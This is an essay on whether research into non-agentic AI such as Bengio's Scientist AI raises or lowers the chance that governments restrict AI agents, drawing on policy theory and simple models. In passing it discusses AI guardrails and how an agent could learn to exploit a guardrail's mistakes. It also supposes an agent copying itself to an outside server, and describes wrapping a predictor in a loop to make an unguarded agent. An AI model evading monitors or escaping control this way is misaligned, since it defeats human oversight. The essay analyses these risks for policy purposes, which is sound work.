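# Does preparing non-agentic AI make restrictions on AI agents more likely?

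## The claim and the AI designs it concerns

Non-agentic AI is artificial intelligence built to answer questions, make predictions or explain observations rather than to pursue goals in the world. Some researchers are developing it as an alternative to AI agents, which choose and carry out actions over many steps to reach a goal, with little human direction. Their main reason is safety. A capable agent could escape human control if its goals differed from those its developers intended, while a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to try.

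Potential funders of this research have to judge how useful it would be. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that governments will restrict AI agents. Non-agentic AI would matter most if they did, because it would have to take over work that agents could no longer do. The funder might therefore estimate what a good alternative would be worth under a restriction, multiply by 0.1, and compare the result with the value of other uses of the money.

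In this calculation, the grant doesn't affect the 10%. But people may accept a ban more readily when they have an alternative to agents, so the grant might raise the 10% to 11% or 15%. If restricting agents would prevent a catastrophe, one extra percentage point could be worth more than everything the alternative does after a ban. The grant could also leave the odds unchanged, or lower them if a safer option reduced the pressure on lawmakers. So the funder needs to know whether an alternative would raise or lower the 10%, and by how much.

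### What makes a system an agent

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the lead author of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper says agency depends on three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits its data does not, though it acquires a preference if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

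Language models are hard to classify. A model that has only learned to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed by this test. Companies usually make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt, let other software carry out whatever the model proposes, and feed the results back in. Agency therefore depends partly on what people build around a model, and a law that defined agents by the model alone would miss some of them.

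Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. On this view, a non-agentic replacement seems possible because developers could keep the intelligence, which supplies much of the benefit, and remove the other two pillars.

### Scientist AI and tool AI

Scientist AI is Bengio's proposed design for such a system. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and gives each theory a probability. Theories gain weight by fitting the data and lose it by being long: ten extra bits of description cut a theory's starting probability by a factor of 1,024. The other part is a question-answering system, which Bengio and colleagues call an inference machine. It takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how probable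 Y is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Here D is the data and the sum runs over all theories T. Suppose two theories remain, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the question is whether a new drug will harm patients. The chance of harm is 1% under the first theory and 50% under the second. The overall chance of harm is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 15.7%. A predictor that used only the more likely theory would give 1%. Realistic questions involve too many theories to compute the full sum, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it.

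Much of the design is meant to keep the system from developing goals. The system keeps no memory between queries. A later and more formal account, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also requires "consequence-invariant" training, meaning that developers never select a predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. For example, a forecaster that aims for long-run accuracy could do better by making the world more predictable, which would give it a reason to influence events. Developers must also label the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from X itself, since a system that merely imitates human writers may pick up their motives too. So far, there is a list of requirements for this labelling but no finished algorithm. The *Research* page of LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, now describes a generator that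 proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them.

Developers could also use a Scientist AI to check agents' actions, or put it at the centre of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the second arrangement, in which an external scaffold receives the goal, makes the plan and proposes the actions.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws the line in a different place. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would bar only systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Anything short of that can be what Aguirre calls tool AI, provided people keep it under meaningful control. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives two examples. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo is very capable but narrow. Systems with two of the three properties would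 stay legal but need much more careful management. A Scientist AI would fall in this group because it is a smart and general "oracle" that does not act by itself.

The two proposals overlap but require different things of an alternative to AI agents. Tool AI includes some agents, such as the bidding bot, so a law along Aguirre's lines would leave much existing automation alone. Predictors like Scientist AI would have to take over much more work if the law banned every goal-directed system. Bengio and colleagues do not ask for such a ban either. They think people might safely run narrow agents, such as driving software. So even before any research on alternatives, how much a society gives up depends on which systems the law restricts.

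### What counts as a restriction

For the funder's 10%, a restriction is a binding legal limit on building or deploying agents above some level of autonomy or capability. A company's voluntary pause doesn't count, because the company can end it as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

The strictest form of restriction is a ban on a whole class of agents, though nearly all the proposed bans are conditional. In a 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote of banning powerful autonomous systems "unless proven safe", and the website of Keep The Future Human says that nobody should build systems with all three of Aguirre's properties until their security is guaranteed. A ban with an exception for proven safety is close to a licence, under which a developer may release an agent only after a regulator approves it. The two differ mostly in how hard the test is to pass, and a licence works as a ban if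 no developer can pass its test.

A cap lets agents operate up to a limit. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose legal ceilings on a system's measured agency, with lower limits in sensitive industries. Their measure scores how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. Unlike Bengio's pillars, it leaves out intelligence. The scores would come from probes that read a model's internal activity, a method Boddy and Joseph say still needs testing across different agents and fields. Aguirre would instead cap computing power for both training and running a system, which limits agents indirectly.

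Some milder proposals don't meet the definition of a restriction. Boddy and Joseph suggest insurance premiums that rise with an agent's measured agency, and Aguirre suggests strict liability for harm done by the most dangerous systems. Both measures would make agents more expensive without forbidding them. Compulsory testing counts as a restriction only if a failed test keeps the agent off the market.

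Whether 10% is a reasonable estimate depends on which of these the funder has in mind. It could be far too low for a licence for agents in hospitals and far too high for a worldwide ban on general-purpose agents. The licence would also create less need for an alternative, because most agents would go on working.

### The argument in three links

The case for thinking that research changes the odds runs as follows:

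1. Research on non-agentic AI produces an alternative that lawmakers and businesses find credible.
2. That alternative lowers the cost of restriction, which is the benefit a society gives up by restricting agents after counting what other systems can supply.
3. The lower cost makes governments more likely to restrict agents.

Whether research can produce a credible alternative is a technical question. The evidence comes from prototypes and from examining which of the jobs people give to agents require only prediction or explanation.

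The cost of restricting agents depends on the same technical evidence, but also on why people want agents. Suppose agents would bring a country $100 billion a year in benefits, and non-agentic systems could supply $60 billion of that. A ban on agents would then cost $40 billion a year, and research that let non-agentic systems supply $70 billion would reduce the cost to $30 billion. Such research works if the missing benefits are things like medical discoveries, which a better predictor could help to deliver, but it works badly if they come from acting faster than a rival. A reader posting as Linch made this objection in a comment on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Linch imagined two armies, one with an AI that answers questions about where to aim and the other with an AI that holds the gun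 and fires. The first army would be at a disadvantage even if its AI were just as intelligent.

Whether governments respond to a lower cost of restriction is a political question, and most of the evidence on it comes from outside AI. Economists and political scientists have modelled when governments regulate and tested statistically whether cheaper alternatives lead to stricter rules. There are also histories of earlier bans, most importantly the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Survey experiments can show whether people support a ban more when they hear of a substitute, and some laws make a ban conditional on a substitute being available. The evidence from AI itself is a short record of limits on the technology. A rival view is that shocking events lead to restrictions, largely regardless of how much the restrictions cost.

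The argument fails if any step in it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grant has a one-in-five chance of producing a credible alternative that would not otherwise exist, and that such an alternative would raise the probability of restriction from 10% to 20%. The grant then raises that probability by two percentage points on average. If politicians ignore what would be lost by restricting agents, the grant adds nothing, however good the technology is.

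### Who has made the argument

Bengio and Aguirre each supply parts of this argument, but neither sets out all of it as a prediction. One sentence by Bengio and colleagues comes closest. They describe companies and countries as caught in a race that only global coordination can stop, then hope that if people could get many of AI's benefits safely, "it may be easier to coordinate on global regulations". But they make this point in passing in a long technical paper, and they don't estimate how much easier coordination would become or give an example of this happening before.

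Bengio makes weaker claims elsewhere. *AI Scientists* recommends banning autonomous systems if AI can be useful without acting in the world. The post adds that this would still leave the political problem of getting people, organisations and countries to comply, especially where unsafe systems would bring a military or commercial advantage. In a magazine article, *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), Bengio presents Scientist AI as a practical and more secure alternative to agents, which is a claim about safety and usefulness. Asked at a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, how to convince the top laboratories not to develop agents, Bengio replied, "We're not going to be able to do that." Bengio said that only regulation could restrain them, but did not suggest that Scientist AI would bring it about.

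Bengio has also given a different explanation for the lack of restrictions. On a World Economic Forum podcast recorded at Davos, he said he saw very little political will for international coordination and attributed this to governments underestimating how powerful AI could become. If that is right, a better alternative to agents does not address the main obstacle, because a government that sees no danger has little reason to restrict agents even when it would lose little by doing so.

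Aguirre argues more directly than anyone else that a restriction might require little sacrifice. Without the barred systems, according to *Engineering the future*, "we may lose surprisingly little". Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this a real loss, but adds that humanity could still build the more powerful systems later, once it knew how to do so safely. The essay's last chapter, *The choice before us*, says that hard global limits would leave room for an enormous AI industry. These arguments would help persuade people to accept a restriction. But Aguirre says political and social will is missing, and expects it to come from a widespread realisation of what AI developers are doing. One of Aguirre's proposals also puts the law before the alternatives, by exempting developers of more limited systems from strict liability to encourage them to build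 such systems.

Michael Dickens, another reader who commented on the 80,000 Hours interview, also puts the ban first, finding Scientist AI more promising in a world that has already banned superintelligent AI, because developers could then settle on it as the safe approach and build it carefully. If the ban has to come first, the research is useful only after a restriction that it did not help bring about, and the funder is right to leave the 10% unchanged.

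## Theory: are restrictions driven by cost or by crisis?

An alternative to agents can make a ban more likely only if governments care what the ban would cost. On the cost-driven view, governments restrict a technology once restricting it costs little relative to the harm this would prevent, while on the crisis-driven view they restrict it after a shocking event, largely regardless of cost. Economists and political scientists developed both views with pollution, accidents and economic policy in mind. A small model that includes both makes it easier to see where they disagree.

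### A threshold for restriction

Let C be the yearly cost of restricting agents, and H the yearly harm a government believes this would prevent. The government restricts agents when H exceeds C. An alternative that supplies a share *a* of what agents provide lowers the cost to (1 − a)C. With the earlier figures, C is $100 billion and *a* is 0.6, so the new cost is $40 billion.

A government that puts the harm at $20 billion will leave agents alone with or without the alternative. One that puts it at $500 billion will restrict them either way. The alternative changes the decision only if the government's estimate lies between $40 billion and $100 billion. The funder doesn't know what the government will come to believe, so the gain is a probability:

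Gain = P(H > (1 − a)C) − P(H > C) = P((1 − a)C < H ≤ C)

The table applies the formula to three invented cases. In each, the chance of restriction is 10% before the alternative exists.

| What the government may believe about the harm | Chance of restriction at a cost of $100 billion | Chance at $40 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any figure from zero to $111 billion, all equally likely | 10% | 64% | 54 points |
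| Near zero (90% chance) or above $1 trillion (10%) | 10% | 10% | none |
| Near zero (75%), $40–100 billion (15%) or above $1 trillion (10%) | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

In the second row, restrictions are driven purely by crisis. Officials either ignore the harm or find it overwhelming, so lowering the cost of restrictions would not change anyone's decision. In the first row, cost matters a great deal. Two funders could agree that the chance of restriction is 10% today and still disagree by 54 percentage points about how much a non-agentic alternative would raise it.

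A single grant is more likely to improve an existing alternative than to create one. Suppose a grant raises the share from 0.6 to 0.7, which lowers the cost from $40 billion to $30 billion. The grant then makes a difference only if the government's estimate of the harm falls between those two figures. In the first row, the grant adds 9 points. In the third row, it adds nothing because no estimate falls in that range, even though the alternative as a whole adds 15 points.

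H and C are both beliefs, so even an excellent predictor does not change C if no minister has heard of it. If Bengio is right that governments underestimate how powerful AI could become, H may now be close to zero.

### Restriction because it is cheap

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, takes the cost-driven view. It argues that "purely domestic cost-benefit analysis" explains why the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, but rejected the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. American officials thought the Montreal Protocol's benefits to their own country so far exceeded its costs that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. Prominent analyses of Kyoto suggested that its costs to the United States would exceed its benefits.

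H was above C for the ozone treaty and below it for the other. But the treaties differed in both H and C. Ozone loss looked like a large and direct threat to Americans, and the remedy was also cheap, so a funder cannot tell from comparing the treaties how much the cheap remedy contributed by itself. Sunstein also allows that interest groups or moral commitments might override this kind of calculation.

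A worldwide ban on agents would need many governments to agree, and no outside authority can make a country join a treaty or stay in one. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, models treaties under this constraint. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, summarise Barrett's result as showing that a large group of countries holds together when there is little to gain from cooperating, and that otherwise the group is usually very small.

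A country does best by free riding, which means leaving the others to restrain themselves while it does not. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that when cooperation would achieve most, only stiff penalties will deter free riders. Stiff penalties usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so threats to impose them are hard to believe. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett adds that the easy way to get countries to join and comply with a treaty is to ask them to change very little.

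On this theory, having an alternative to agents would reduce what countries give up when they join a treaty restricting agents. The treaty would attract many members if other systems offered most of the same benefits. If agents remained far more useful than anything else, it would have few members or weak rules.

Hoel and de Zeeuw show how research could remove the need for penalties. In their model, each country that adopts a clean technology gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Adoption costs less as countries spend more on research. Once the cost drops to 1, each country adopts the technology out of self-interest.

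Suppose ten countries must together spend 40 units on research to bring the cost of adopting the technology down to 1 each. If each pays 4 for research, all ten adopt. Each receives 10 in benefits, pays 5 in total, and comes out 5 ahead. If one country kept its 4, the technology would stay too expensive for anyone to adopt alone and that country would lose the whole benefit, so no country has a reason to hold back. The arrangement still works if the research costs as much as 90 units, when the countries just break even. But it can also fail to start, because no country gains by paying for research when none of the others do.

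Barrett was more pessimistic in 2006, concluding that a treaty centred on new technology generally did no better than an ordinary one. In that analysis the cost of adoption was fixed, so the optimistic result depends on research continuing to lower it.

It also depends on assumptions that suit clean technology better than AI. A country that adopts the clean technology stops polluting, whereas a country could run Scientist AI and still keep its agents. The model also assumes that a country's adoption cost does not depend on its rivals' choices. But a country would lose little by giving up agents if every other country did the same, and possibly be ruined if a hostile neighbour did not, as Linch's example of the two armies suggests. Better predictors might remove almost all of the civilian loss without reducing the military one. Countries would then still need a treaty, with all the difficulties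 Barrett describes.

Governments would find it easier to fund research jointly than to agree on restricting AI agents. *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* recommends that countries jointly fund basic research into new energy technologies, because such an agreement needs no enforcement. If the same holds for AI, governments might jointly fund non-agentic systems well before they were ready to restrict agents, so a funder should not take joint funding as a sign that a ban is close.

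### Restriction because of a shock

Cost matters much less in the political scientist Thomas Birkland's account of how laws change. In *After Disaster*, he studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that draw citizens' and policymakers' attention to a problem and often lead them to demand solutions.

Some disasters change policy far more than others. Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over legislation on cleaning up oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Public outrage at the highly visible damage ended the deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to politics that were already highly polarised.

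The oil spill fits the crisis-driven view well. The tanker wreck didn't make cleanup rules cheaper, so the change must have come from H. If AI is similar, an agent that shut down a hospital in front of television cameras would do more to bring about restrictions than one that quietly copied itself to an outside server, even if engineers found the second event more alarming. Either event would have less effect once political parties had taken fixed sides on AI.

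But the law Congress passed dealt with cleanups, and it cost far less than a ban on oil tankers would have. The case is good evidence that a shock can force through a moderately expensive rule, but weak evidence that a shock would be enough for a ban on agents, which would deprive a country of much more.

### What people reach for in a crisis

The economist Milton Friedman also thought that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change. In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he added that what people do in the crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought it was the job of thinkers to develop alternatives and keep them available until politicians needed them. The case for funding non-agentic AI in advance is nearly the same. On this view, the research can't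 cause the crisis but does affect what happens next.

*The Tide in the Affairs of Men* (Friedman and Friedman, 1989) applies the idea to history. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, and Britain repealed the corn laws, its tariffs on grain, 70 years later. The American Socialist Party's candidate won less than 1% of the vote in the 1928 presidential election, yet by 1980 almost every economic proposal in the party's 1928 platform had become law. The essay treats the Napoleonic Wars as the catalyst in the first case and the Great Depression in the second.

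The Friedmans' examples are all ideas that were adopted. They do not count the crises that passed while a well-developed idea went unused, so their history cannot show how much having an idea ready improves its chances of adoption. The delays in their examples should also worry anyone planning for the next few years of AI. Finally, the ideas were policies, whereas Scientist AI is a technology.

That last difference matters for the theory that John Kingdon, a political scientist, set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its central metaphor, in which problems, policies and politics run as separate streams. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, and advocates can briefly join the streams. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that three conditions must hold at once: people pay close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists,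 and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Most windows close before anyone can use them. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so advocates may need to have a solution ready beforehand.

Cost also matters in this theory. According to The Evaluation Exchange's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), proposals do better when they are technically feasible, reasonable in cost, compatible with decision-makers' values and appealing to the public. A good alternative to agents would lower the cost of a ban and perhaps make it more popular.

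In Kingdon's sense, the solution would be a proposed law with a workable definition of an agent and some means of enforcement, not Scientist AI itself. Even if Scientist AI were finished when a crisis came, legislators would have nothing to vote on unless someone had drafted the law. Boddy and Joseph's ceilings on measured agency and Aguirre's caps on computing power are early attempts at such a law. A funder who accepts Kingdon's theory should therefore ask whether the technology or the draft law is further from ready, since the same money might achieve more if spent on the draft.

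The draft would also compete with other proposals. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, describes a policy window as a chance for advocates to push their "pet solutions". Everyone else with a proposal gets the same chance. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines successful adoption as the formal selection of one idea from competing alternatives. After an AI disaster, those alternatives to a ban on agents would include compulsory insurance, new testing rules and whatever else people had prepared.

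Kingdon's theory is easier to apply than to test, because in hindsight almost any law looks like a meeting of the three streams. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, says the theory is popular because its flexible concepts fit most contexts, but that this flexibility is also a weakness. He adds that most scholars use the theory superficially. The theory gives a good reason to prepare early, but it can't be used to estimate how much preparation helps.

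### The mixed case in numbers

The threshold model can produce an estimate if we assume values for its inputs. Suppose that governments restrict agents only after a crisis and that each year brings a 10% chance of one. Without an alternative, 20% of crises raise H above C for long enough to produce a lasting restriction. With the alternative, H only has to exceed (1 − a)C, which happens in 35% of crises. The extra 15% of crises are bad enough to justify a ban costing $40 billion a year but not one costing $100 billion.

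The chance of restriction in any one year is the chance of a crisis times the chance that the crisis leads to a restriction. The chance over five years is one minus the chance of getting through all five without a restriction:

- Without the alternative: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 a year, and 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% over five years.
- With the alternative: 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.035 a year, and 1 − 0.965⁵ = 16.3% over five years.

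The alternative adds 6.7 percentage points to the five-year chance of restriction. None of the theorists supplies these inputs, and the result depends heavily on them. If the yearly chance of a crisis were 2% instead of 10%, the five-year chance of restriction would rise only from 2.0% to 3.5%. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one crisis in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even an alternative that turned every crisis into a ban could not raise the chance of restriction above that.

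The completion date also matters. An alternative that became available only after three years would help only in the last two, and the five-year chance would be 1 − 0.98³ × 0.965², or 12.4%. More than half of the gain would be lost. This illustrates Cairney and Zahariadis's warning that windows close.

Fear also fades, so the example counts only lasting restrictions. Suppose an accident raises perceived harm to $150 billion a year, and two years later the figure has settled at $60 billion. A ban costing $100 billion would pass in the first month, but legislators would have a reason to repeal it once perceived harm fell. If an alternative cut the ban's cost to $40 billion, they would have a reason to keep it. So an alternative could be valuable even in a crisis severe enough for a ban to pass without one.

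### Who would lobby for a restriction

So far, C has meant the loss to society as a whole. But politicians hear mostly from particular groups, which may gain from a rule that is bad for everyone else. The economist Bruce Yandle learned this while reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle (1983) recalls planning to teach regulators some economics, then finding that some industries feared economists would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. Businesses and workers wanted protection from competition, technological change and losses that threatened profits and jobs.

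Yandle argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that social regulation lasts when it is supported both by groups with moral reasons and by groups that profit from it. The title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol when the legal shops were shut. Groups like the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and groups like the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on supporting the law.

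One of Yandle's cases is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. Logging limits closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, while the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own. Lumber prices soared, and the company's first-quarter earnings rose 81% from the year before. Weyerhaeuser had been paying biologists to search for owl habitat on land it did not own. Yandle collects examples like this one but does not count the regulations that survived without a bootlegger, so "it takes both" is only a plausible generalisation.

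For a restriction on agents, AI safety campaigners are the obvious Baptists. The bootlegger could be a company that sells the alternative, like DuPont, which stood to profit from replacements when governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. LawZero can make the moral and technical case for a restriction, but as a non-profit it has no shareholders who would profit from one. If it published its designs for anyone to use, no company would have an exclusive product to protect either.

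Meanwhile, the companies that make agents would oppose a ban just as strongly. Suppose that $30 billion of the $100 billion that agents bring in each year is profit for these companies. A free predictor could lower the cost of a ban to society by giving customers much of what they would lose, but the companies would still lose their $30 billion. An alternative that they could sell at a profit would weaken their resistance much more, even if it were technically worse.

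Other groups might act as bootleggers. Unions and professional associations could want protection from agents that do their members' work, but they would want it whether or not a non-agentic alternative existed, and a very good predictor might threaten some of the same jobs. Established agent developers might welcome a costly licence because it could keep new competitors out. Yandle observes that environmental rules give established producers a similar advantage, since they usually set stricter limits for new plants than for existing ones. Start-ups might sell Scientist AI as a monitor for agents. They would profit from a law that made monitoring compulsory, but they would lose that market if agents were banned.

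Yandle's theory predicts that a non-agentic alternative from a non-profit would attract commercial support for licences and compulsory checks on agents more easily than for a ban. It also predicts that a ban would become more likely if companies began to earn substantial revenue from non-agentic products that agents were displacing.

### Observations that would separate the models

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If cost drives restriction, some limits should arrive in years without a crisis, soon after a good alternative appears. If crises drive it, limits should cluster after them. The mixed case, where both matter, predicts the same clustering, so finding that laws usually follow disasters would not show that alternatives have no effect. Testing that requires comparing similar crises, some with a substitute ready and some without. If only crises matter, restrictions should follow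 equally often in both groups.

Which uses of agents are restricted first would also help show whether cost or crisis drives restrictions. If cost does, governments would start where a predictor can do most of the agent's job, as it might in medical diagnosis, and leave alone the uses that depend on acting quickly. If restrictions are driven by crisis, they would start with the use in which the accident happened. If a market crash led to a lasting ban on trading agents that no other system could replace, that would be strong evidence against the cost-driven model.

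Repeals are another way to test the mixed case, which predicts that bans passed in a panic will last longer where people have an alternative to use. Lobbying records can test Yandle's theory. If a strict and durable limit on agents passed with campaigners supporting it and the whole industry opposing it, that would show that such limits don't need bootleggers.

An expected ban can also lead companies to develop substitutes. In the Policy Exchange pamphlet, Barrett describes a feedback loop under the Montreal Protocol in which governments could phase out a chemical once experts had identified an alternative, and the prospect of more phase-outs gave companies a reason to look for more alternatives. Bans and substitutes will therefore tend to appear together even where the expected ban produced the substitute. The best cases for testing whether substitutes make bans more likely are those where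 the substitute was invented for unrelated reasons before anyone discussed a ban.

AI will not provide enough crises to test whether having an alternative ready makes restrictions more likely. If restrictions followed 20% of crises without an alternative and 35% of crises with one, a researcher would need about 135 crises of each kind to detect the difference with conventional statistical confidence. At one crisis every ten years, that would take about 2,700 years. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from other technologies, which had different substitutes and dangers.

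## Theory: reasons the effect could be zero or negative

In the analysis so far, an alternative to agents changes only how much people would give up by banning them. But research on non-agentic AI could also change how much harm people expect from agents, how well a ban would work, and what rival countries could do with agents of their own. Some of these changes would make a ban less likely.

### Guardrails make agents easier to accept

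LawZero plans to start by adding safeguards to agents rather than replacing them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail on other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini. LawZero plans to demonstrate working products in 2027. When Canada and Germany gave LawZero C$300 million in September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* also described a system for monitoring agents.

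A guardrail checks an action before an agent carries it out. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the action, and the guardrail blocks the action if the difference is too large. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* applies this test to the predictor's own answers, using the odds of harm. Suppose the chance of a data leak is 0.1% if an agent does nothing and 1% if it sends an email. Sending the email multiplies the odds by about ten, so a guardrail that lets the odds at most double would block it.

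If ministers trust the guardrail, they will expect less harm from agents. Let *g* be the share of perceived harm that it removes. As before, *a* is the share of agents' benefits that other systems can supply, H is the perceived harm and C is the original cost of a ban. The government now bans agents when

(1 − g)H > (1 − a)C, which is the same as H > C × (1 − a)/(1 − g).

The research makes a ban more likely if *a* is larger than *g*, and less likely if *g* is larger. The table uses the earlier example in which a ban would cost $100 billion a year and the government's original estimate of the harm could be anything up to $111 billion.

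| Benefits replaced (*a*) | Perceived harm removed (*g*) | Original estimate of harm needed for a ban | Chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 billion | 10% |
| 60% | None | $40 billion | 64% |
| 60% | 30% | $57 billion | 49% |
| 60% | 60% | $100 billion | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | $129 billion | 0% |

The last row may be the best guide to the next few years, because LawZero plans to have a guardrail ready well before it has anything that could replace most agents. Guardrails could also raise C, because hospitals and banks that had avoided agents might start using them and would then have more to lose from a ban.

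Bengio also wants to build an agent. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his earlier presentations had focused on non-agentic predictors, but that people were demanding agents. He plans to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and to use the answers to choose actions. The same neural network would estimate the harm, and developers would train it to avoid plans that depend on its least reliable estimates. Bengio had already called this research a possible path to safe agents at the start of his April 2025 talk. If the plan succeeds, companies will have a good argument against banning agents as a class.

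Bengio answers that governments would find it "much easier to regulate" if there were a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI. That is plausible for a licensing law, which would ban only agents that nobody has shown to be safe. If agents were worth $100 billion a year and safe ones could supply 95% of that, outlawing the rest would cost only $5 billion a year. But safe agents would also weaken the case for banning all agents, so the research could make licensing more likely and a complete ban less likely.

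If the guardrail removes as much harm as people think, a lower chance of a ban does no damage, because a ban is then less necessary. The danger is that people overestimate the guardrail. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the formal safety case covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He also told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. The first product would have this weakness because it would be added to other companies' agents.

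Small risks can also compound. If an agent took 500 approved actions and each raised the odds of a disaster by 1%, they could multiply the odds by about 145. If perceived harm fell by 60% while actual harm fell by only 20%, a funder would have helped to prevent a ban that was still needed.

### Voluntary safety can forestall a law

Companies might adopt guardrails to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a contest between companies and consumers, in which consumers must pay to organise politically. Consumers organise only if a law would be a large enough improvement on what companies already do. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by restraining themselves until the remaining gain from a law is too small to justify the expense of organising.

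A simplified version with invented numbers shows the role of AI research. Suppose a campaign to ban agents would cost its supporters $3 billion and have a 50% chance of success. The ban would be worth $10 billion to them and cost companies $12 billion. The supporters' expected benefit is $5 billion, which is more than the campaign costs, so they campaign, and the companies expect to lose $6 billion.

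Now suppose the companies can take precautions that are worth $5 billion to the campaigners. A ban would then add only another $5 billion, and a 50% chance of that is worth $2.5 billion, so the campaign no longer pays. If the precautions mean withdrawing agents from risky work, at a cost of $8 billion, the companies will risk the campaign instead. But if a guardrail gives the same protection for $2 billion, they will install it. By making precautions cheaper, the research has cut the chance of a ban from 50% to zero.

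The campaigners gain from this because they get $5 billion for certain, whereas the campaign would have given them $2 billion on average after its costs. But they lose if the guardrail works less well than they believed, and so might people abroad or in future generations, whose interests the calculation left out.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic pollution when membership of conservation groups grew. They used this membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, so the finding is evidence that companies respond to the threat, but not that their response prevented any laws. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests another reason why voluntary programmes and weak laws might appear together. Governments may turn to voluntary agreements when political opposition has already made a tax impossible,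 in which case the agreement did not prevent the tax.

Voluntary action can also lead to stricter rules. Innes and Sam (2008) note that companies may cut pollution to encourage standards that raise their rivals' costs. For the same reason, an AI company that had already paid for a guardrail might, like Yandle's bootleggers, support making guardrails compulsory, though not a ban on agents.

Pre-emption also needs almost every company to cooperate, since one developer selling agents without safeguards could cause an accident that revives the campaign. It is most likely to work while a few companies control the most capable agents and voters see those companies' precautions as a substitute for a law. Survey experiments can test whether voters see them that way.

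### A predictor can become an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic reasons. As with a language model, software could run a loop that acts on each answer and adds the result to the next question, so the growing question would serve as the AI's memory. Comparing 20 possible actions at each of 1,000 steps would take only 20,000 queries.

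*From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts even a question-answering system as an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its answers are a limited kind of action. A law restricting agents would have to draw a line somewhere between answering one question and running the system in a loop.

Excellent predictors could create what some people who worry about AI risk call a planning overhang. If the predictors already exist when someone builds a goal-seeking program, the program can use them at once, so even a crude agent could plan far better than its builder could have managed alone. Without the predictors, early illegal agents might plan badly, and the authorities would have more time to find them.

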